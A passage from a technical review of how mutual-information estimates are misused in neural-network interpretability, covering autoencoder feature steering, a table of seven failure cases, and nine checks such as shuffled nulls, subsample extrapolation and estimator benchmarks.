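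The same study shows why a steering test needs a comparison with random directions. In Qwen, random vectors also reduced the variety of the text, by about a third, when they disturbed the activations as much as the features did. But suppressing three related features at once sometimes made the model fill recipes and instructions with meaningless codes, which random vectors rarely did. This happened in 7 of 72 responses with the three features, 6 of 2,400 with random vectors, and none of 360 with other groups of three features suppressed. So this damage depends on which features are suppressed, not just on the size of the change.

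### Better labels

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that poor labels explain much of the disappointment with autoencoders. They were responding to AxBench, a 2025 benchmark on which autoencoders steered worse than simple baselines. Language models had generated the labels used in that comparison from passages that activated the features.

Jørgensen and Hansen used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball". They measured how often each feature fired within a post and matched each feature to the tag it predicted best. They required at least 50 posts per tag, removed features with very low output scores, and kept the 50 best matches. These features steered Gemma-2-9B less well than prompting, but on several forums they did about as well as the benchmark's reference result for LoRA, a method that trains a small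 set of additional weights.

Most surprisingly, performance hardly changed when they removed the output-score filter, so features that merely predicted the tags well also tended to steer towards those topics. This seems to conflict with Arad and colleagues' finding that features with high input scores steer poorly, but the two studies measure different things. An input score concerns the tokens that activate a feature, while a good match to a tag requires the feature to fire repeatedly across posts on a topic. Features that do this may be more likely to influence the subject of a whole response.

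Better names are only part of the explanation. Even with their original labels, the selected features steered better than random ones, so the procedure had also found features that were easier to steer with. The new concepts were also simpler, which improved prompting results too. Finally, the 50 best matches on a forum are weak evidence about a typical feature.

The minimum of 50 posts guards against chance matches, which are a serious risk when each tag could be matched to any of about 131,000 features. In an earlier version with a minimum of 20, a standard matching score gave poor results, but it worked much better with the minimum at 50. Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that the higher minimum was the reason but did not test this separately. They also failed to steer Llama-3.1-8B well with the same approach, so it is unclear how far their result extends beyond Gemma.

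Even when the labels are good, the features with the highest statistical scores may not be the best set for steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that choosing them is suboptimal across several methods and tasks. One reason is that an autoencoder can split a concept among several features. Features whose vectors point in a similar direction to a probe for the behaviour tended to steer about equally well, so selecting only by score can leave out useful ones.

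## How errors spread and which checks catch them

In all seven cases so far, researchers used information estimates to support something else, such as a theory, a ranking, a graph or a steering vector.

| Case | Estimator | Dimension | Samples | Failure | Built on the estimate | Check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information plane | Plug-in, 30 bins per unit | Up to 10 units per hidden layer | All 4,096 inputs | Trend depends on bin width, while the true value is constant | Theory that compression explains generalization | Change the bin width |
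| Superfluous information in a classifier | Weighted nearest-neighbour | 200 units, reduced to 4 | 1,000 images | Some estimates are negative | Timing of compression | Vary the code size |
| Mutations in ESM-2 | MINE critic | 2,560 | 7,352 for training, 613 for testing | Contrast shrinks from −0.107 to −0.017 in a rerun | Claim that later layers lose higher-order information | Repeat runs and pairings |
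| Peaks in reasoning models | HSIC | Thousands of units | 100 problems, with the samples behind each score unclear | Peaks come and go with the bandwidth | List of thinking tokens | Change the bandwidth, or use an unrelated answer |
| BERT against fastText in Turkish | Probe loss | 768 and 300 | 37,769 training words | Impossible ranking | Comparison of representations | Data-processing inequality |
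| Graph of attention heads | Plug-in | One position per token | 500 problems | Scores equal ln 500 | Order for pruning heads | Compare with ln N |
| Features for steering | Plug-in, summed over features | 65,536 features | Over 20,000 texts | Sum includes noise and counts shared information repeatedly | Steering vectors | Matched random features |

More data would have solved only some of these problems. The information plane already covered every possible input, and the head scores would have risen only to a higher limit. The steering scores are the most reliable of the seven, because each one is accurate for its own feature.

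### How an error reaches the conclusion

A bias that is the same in every layer does not change the layers' ranking. Suppose two layers hold 0.6 and 0.2 nats about a label, and the estimator adds 0.3 to both. The estimates, 0.9 and 0.5, have the right order and difference, but their ratio has fallen from 3 to 1.8. If the estimator instead misses 30% of the information in both layers, the order and ratio are correct but the difference is too small. Song and Ermon note that an estimator that is off by a constant factor can still be useful when the goal is only to increase or reduce the information.

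Biases are rarely so uniform. Suppose each of ten layers holds 1 nat, and the estimate is exact for the first layer, 5% too low for the second and so on up to 45% too low for the tenth. The plotted estimates then fall steadily from 1 nat to 0.55, as if information were lost with depth. In the seven cases, the bias could vary with the scale of the activations (binning and HSIC), with their entropy (the head graph) or with how much a short code left out (nearest neighbours).

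Reporting the highest of several noisy estimates tends to overstate the true value. If 31 layers have the same true value and independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 nats, the highest estimate will be about 0.2 nats too high on average. The same bias appears when someone picks the best feature or steering strength and reports its score on the data used to choose it. Choosing the layer, feature or strength on one half of the data and measuring it on the other half avoids this bias.

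Subtraction makes relative errors larger. If two estimates are 1.00 and 0.90 nats, each with an independent error of about 5%, their difference is 0.10 nats with an error of about 0.07, or 70%. Errors that both estimates share cancel, but the biases in a synergy estimate do not.

An intervention can also succeed when the stated reason for it is wrong. Removing heads or steering with features tests the heads or features that a score selected, and a faulty score can select good ones. The pruning score for GPT-2 beat random selection even though it probably reflected only each head's own entropy. Song and Ermon similarly suggest that mutual information may have little to do with the success of methods that train networks by maximizing estimates of it.

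### Nine checks

The checks below run roughly from cheapest to most expensive. The pass criteria are reasonable starting points, since the field has no agreed thresholds.

| Check | Procedure | Passes if | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled null | Mismatch the pairs and repeat the whole analysis | The real estimate exceeds all of 99 shuffled ones | Underestimation, and dependence that comes from a shortcut |
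| Ceiling | Compare the estimate with ln N or the estimator's own limit | It is at least 1 nat below | Errors below the ceiling |
| Growing subsamples | Repeat on halves, thirds and smaller parts | The estimate is flat, or changes in a straight line with the number of parts | Errors that do not depend on sample size |
| Seeds and pairings | Retrain, and form mismatched pairs in other ways | The sign is the same in six seeds and under every pairing | Errors common to all runs |
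| Second estimator family | Repeat with a method that has different weaknesses | The order and the differences are similar | Weaknesses that both methods share |
| Rescaling | Apply a reversible change to the activations | The change in the estimate is within its normal spread | Estimates that are constant and wrong |
| Synthetic calibration | Use artificial data with known information, matched in dimension and sample size | Errors are smaller than the effect of interest, and the estimate is near zero for independent data | Differences between artificial and real data |
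| Untrained network | Repeat with random weights | The pattern disappears or is much weaker | Changes in scale that training causes |
| Matched intervention | Compare the chosen parts with similar random ones | The chosen set beats all of 19 random sets | Whether information explains the success |

### Shuffled pairs and ceilings

A shuffled null should repeat every step that used the pairing, including any choice of layer or bandwidth. Researchers who report the best of 31 layers should also take the best of 31 in each shuffle, so that the null includes the inflation from taking a maximum. Each shuffle should keep related samples together, such as several responses to one prompt. A random permutation leaves one pair matched on average, so Rahimimovassagh and colleagues used derangements, which mismatch every pair.

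The null also has to come from the same estimator as the score. In the protein audit, the threshold that separated a score from noise was about 0.008 nats for MINE and 0.038 for InfoNCE, so a score of 0.02 would count as evidence of dependence with MINE but not with InfoNCE. For a critic, each shuffle means training a new network, so 99 shuffles may take too much compute, but a few are enough to reveal a large false score.

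A score can fail this check even when the variables depend on each other. Saturated scores like those in the head graph stay the same after shuffling whether or not the heads depend on each other, so subtracting the null gives zero.

A graph needs a stricter test because it contains many links. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) tests 28,512 possible links between GPT-2's 144 attention heads. If none were real, a 5% test on each link would still select about 1,400. The study instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false links among those selected, to 5%. It selects 1,051 links, of which about 53 or fewer should be false. The study also divides the graph into groups of closely linked heads, and one group of 30 contains all five induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. The study identified these heads separately, by their behaviour, so their grouping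 independently supports the graph.

Comparing an estimate with its upper limit requires no new computation. The limit is ln N for a plug-in estimate from N samples that are all different, and the logarithm of the batch size for InfoNCE. Computer arithmetic can create another limit. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* gives the example of two normal variables with a correlation of 0.999999, which share 6.56 nats. Correlations closer to 1 are difficult to represent in standard 32-bit numbers, so estimates of very strong dependence may level off near 6.56 nats even with unlimited data.

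### Subsamples and early stopping

For independent variables with 10 bins each, the plug-in bias is about 0.004 nats with 10,000 samples, 0.008 when the samples are split into two parts of 5,000, and 0.016 when they are split into four parts of 2,500. Because the bias grows in proportion to the number of parts, a straight line through the estimates, extended to zero parts, gives the true value of zero. Saturated estimates instead fall along a curve as the sample shrinks. The head scores would be 6.21, 5.52 and 4.83 nats with 500, 250 and 125 samples.

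The protocol from Abdelaleem and colleagues uses this idea for critics:

1. Choose an estimator suited to the expected amount of information, and a network suited to the type of data.
2. Divide the data into γ equal parts that do not overlap, for each γ from 1 to 10. Estimate the information in each part, starting with a critic that compresses each variable to a single number.
3. Calculate the average and the spread of the estimates for each γ.
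4. Let the critic keep more numbers, and repeat until the estimates stop rising.
5. If the averages form roughly a straight line against γ, extend the line to γ = 0, which represents unlimited data.
6. Report that value with an interval, or report that the estimation failed.

The parts must not overlap because resampling methods such as the bootstrap bias information estimates. A bootstrap sample repeats some pairs, and exact repeats can appear as dependence in the estimate.

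The protocol also includes a rule for when to stop training. A critic's score on its training data keeps rising as the critic memorizes that data, often past the true value, while its score on held-out data rises and then collapses. Abdelaleem and colleagues stop when the held-out score peaks and report the training score at that point. They compare this to choosing the bandwidth of a kernel density estimate by its performance on held-out data.

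Reporting a training score is unusual. They argue that held-out scores tend to be too low because the critic learned from a different sample. Their proof, which they call loose, shows that the held-out score is lower than the training score on average, but not that the training score is close to the truth. Their experiments provide better evidence, as the protocol never overestimated by a significant amount. Applying the same rule to shuffled pairs would test whether it gives a result near zero when it should. Gulati and colleagues also use the rule, but they smooth the held-out curve over 20 passes through the data before finding its peak, which makes the choice less sensitive to noise.

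In one test, two sets of 500 measurements shared 4 bits of information through ten underlying variables. The extrapolated estimate was almost exactly right with only 256 samples. A more realistic test paired a rotated and rescaled image of a digit with a different, noisy image of the same digit. The images in each pair shared only the digit's identity, which is 3.32 bits of information. With 16,384 pairs, the protocol gave 3.13 ± 0.12 bits. A kink in the plot suggested that fewer than about 4,000 pairs would give too low an estimate. About 512 pairs were enough to detect some dependence, so detecting shared information can take far less data than measuring it.

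The method underestimated the information when the dependence had many dimensions. When the same 4 bits were spread over 100 underlying variables, the estimate was still below 4 bits with about 100,000 samples. It stayed far below 4 bits when they were spread over all 500. A low estimate for a real layer could therefore mean that the layer holds little information, or that the information is spread across many weak signals.

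An estimate can also pass the subsample test because it is at a ceiling, as InfoNCE was in the earlier test with 8 bits. Abdelaleem and colleagues found that a version of SMILE with noisy codes stayed accurate in that test, unlike ordinary SMILE.

### Seeds, runs and pairings

The protein audit ends with a six-item checklist for claims about interaction orders:

1. Use mismatched pairs to find the score that noise alone can produce.
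2. Check for structural shortcuts by comparing critics trained on all subsets together with critics trained on one subset each.
3. Measure stability across seeds, complete reruns and pairing methods.
4. Repeat the analysis at least three times with new seeds and runs before claiming a direction.
5. Test at least two pairing methods on the same trained critic.
6. Do not report a direction unless it survives all these checks.

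The fifth item alone would have stopped the original claim, because the sign of the contrast in the rerun depended on the pairing method. The third and fourth items are weaker than they may appear. If there is no effect and each sign is equally likely, three independent seeds will all give the same sign a quarter of the time, compared with about 3% of the time for six seeds.

The list also omits synthetic calibration, although the abstract describes the protocol as including checks that a signal can be recovered. This omission is serious because the critics' estimates in the audit's artificial test were stable but missed at least 70% of the information. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues derived the list from one protein and a few estimators, and note that its use elsewhere is untested.

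When an effect might be zero, the standard deviation is an easier measure of stability to interpret than the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the average. The audit reports the coefficient of variation. For the retention contrast, it was 0.5 with one pairing method and 14 with another, even though the standard deviation was about 0.025 with both. The second value was so large because the average was close to zero.

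### Comparing estimators

*Beyond Normal* (Czyż, Grabowski and colleagues, 2023) tested nine estimators on 40 artificial tasks with known answers, using 10,000 samples for each. The table shows average estimates in nats for four tasks. The Gaussian formula calculates information from correlations and is exact for normal data with unlimited samples.

| Task (dimensions of each variable) | True value | Histogram | KSG | InfoNCE | Gaussian formula |
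|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, all coordinates related (25) | 1.3 | 9.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Normal, two related pairs (25) | 1.0 | 9.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Normal, two related pairs, then twisted into a spiral (3) | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Student-t, very long tails (2) | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.5 |

The histogram estimate had saturated, since its 9.2 nats equals ln 10,000. KSG did well when the information was spread over all coordinates, but it found only a tenth of the information when two of the 25 pairs carried all of it. InfoNCE could find those pairs. The Gaussian formula was very accurate on normal data but poor on the last two tasks. Czyż and colleagues conclude that tests on normal data make estimators look better than they are. Abdelaleem and colleagues ran their protocol on seven tasks from this benchmark, and it came closer to the true value than ordinary InfoNCE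 on every one.

The 2026 benchmark also found no method that was best overall. Nearest-neighbour methods were best in low dimensions, especially when the dependence was strong. Critic-based estimators handled high dimensions better but could not measure large amounts of information. Estimators that model the full distribution could measure large amounts, but they tended to overestimate with small samples.

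One test in that benchmark is close to how interpretability researchers use these tools. It paired photographs by class and estimated the information between their 16-dimensional embeddings. KSG was within 0.01 nats of the true value and MINE within 0.02. The weighted nearest-neighbour estimator's error equalled the true value every time, as it would if the estimator always returned zero. The compression studies used this type of estimator on four-dimensional codes, so it would be sensible to check their estimates against KSG.

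The second method should be unlikely to share the first's errors, so KSG is a better check on MINE than SMILE is. *Mutual Information Estimation via Normalizing Flows* (Butakov, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2024) describes another option, which is to train reversible networks that make the data as close to normally distributed as possible and then apply the Gaussian formula. Two methods that use the same compression step may also share its errors.

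### Changes that should not matter

The spiral task also tests invariance. It rotates each point by an angle that grows with its distance from the centre, which loses no information. Czyż and colleagues found that estimates generally got worse as the twist became stronger, even with 10,000 samples and only three coordinates in total. In the 2026 benchmark, an estimator called MINDE estimated about 100 nats for normally distributed data with 64 dimensions per variable, where the true value was 128. Its estimate was only 50 when each coordinate followed a uniform distribution, although the dependence was identical.

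For activations, the simplest version of this test multiplies one unit by ten. This has no effect if the analysis already rescales every unit to a standard deviation of 1, so a better test would rotate the activations or cube each value. A saturated plug-in estimate passes all of these tests because it stays at ln N however the activations are changed.

Song and Ermon designed three further tests that work on real data with unknown information. They used images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and estimated how much information an image shares with its own top rows:

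- **Independence:** the estimate should be zero when none of the rows are visible.
- **Data processing:** adding a second copy of the image, paired with fewer of the same rows, should change nothing.
- **Additivity:** using two unrelated images, each paired with its own top rows, should double the estimate.

| Test | InfoNCE | MINE | SMILE | Generative model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Passed | Passed | Passed | Failed |
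| Data processing | Passed | Failed on MNIST | Passed | Failed on CIFAR-10 |
| Additivity | Failed | Failed | Failed | Passed |

The generative model estimates the distributions of the two variables separately and together, then compares them. It did badly when the variables shared little information, while the critics did badly when they shared a lot. With many rows visible, the critics gave about the same estimate for two images as for one. For InfoNCE, an upper limit on the estimate would explain this, because two estimates at that limit have a ratio of 1.

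These tests can be adapted to a network. If we join the activations from two unrelated prompts, and join their labels, the estimate of the information the activations carry about the labels should double. An estimator that fails this test is unsuitable for measuring synergy. If it gives the same value for two independent heads together as for each one alone, the heads will appear redundant.

### Synthetic calibration and real activations

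Butakov and colleagues describe the usual calibration method, which is to generate pairs of variables with known mutual information, transform each variable without losing information, then estimate the mutual information and compare it with the true value. To test a claim about a layer, the artificial data should have the same number of dimensions and samples as the real data, and the true values should cover the range of interest. For a claim that information falls from 0.6 to 0.3 nats, the test should include both values and check the estimated difference.

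The main objection to calibrating on artificial data is that real activations may have clusters, long tails or a few very large units, any of which could cause an error that the test misses. In the protein audit, for example, InfoNCE passed the artificial tests but was unstable on the real data. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues suggest that the weaker, noisier signal in the real data was responsible.

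Failure on artificial data is more informative, but it isn't conclusive either, because an estimator could miss a weak signal and still detect a strong one. The audit's critics missed most of an artificial signal of 0.59 nats, but the real activations contained some dependence strong enough for linear regression to predict almost perfectly.

A better compromise uses real activations with an artificial dependence, as in the earlier tests that replaced correlated labels with random images or proteins. This keeps the real clusters and tails, but it only tests information about easily recognized classes. The 2026 benchmark extends the approach to continuous properties by pairing images by brightness. On raw MNIST images, MINE was off by 0.08 nats when the true value was 1 nat and by 2.3 nats when it was 5. A similar test could pair activations by any property that a researcher can reliably read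 from them, such as prompt length.

### Untrained networks and interventions

A network with random weights can hold real information about its input, so a high estimate for such a network is not necessarily an error, but it does show that training did not create the information. This check requires several random starts because any single one may be unusual. A network trained on shuffled labels is a stricter comparison because its weights have grown but it has learned nothing about the real classes. In the ReLU study from the first section, a network trained this way still appeared to hold most of the information about the true labels.

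Interventions take the most compute because the model has to run again for every change. The random parts used for comparison should match the chosen parts in number, layer and size of disturbance, and random words should match the chosen words in frequency. Using more random sets makes it less likely that the chosen set beats them all by chance. A chosen set that is no better than random has a 1 in 6 chance of beating five random sets and a 1 in 20 chance of beating 19.

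Another useful check is to compare the information score with a simpler ranking, such as entropy for attention heads or output scores for features. If the simpler ranking works just as well, the intervention gives no reason to prefer the information estimate.

### Reporting prediction instead

Researchers can answer many questions about a layer without estimating mutual information. For example, to test whether the activations can predict a label, they can report accuracy, loss or R² on held-out data. These measures are easier to reproduce and to compare with a simple baseline.

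In the protein audit, the researchers refitted 45 of the ESM-2 ridge regressions with more precise arithmetic, and no score changed by more than 0.0015. They also point to a 2025 study that looked for interactions between mutations by comparing the probabilities that protein models assigned to mutated sequences with laboratory measurements. This method required no critic or information estimate.

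Prediction scores depend on the type of predictor. They also need many of the same checks as information estimates, because a probe can exploit a shortcut and picking the best of 31 layers still inflates the score. The scores may also not hold on unfamiliar data. For the protein regressions, this would be easy to test by holding out all sequences that contain a particular amino acid.
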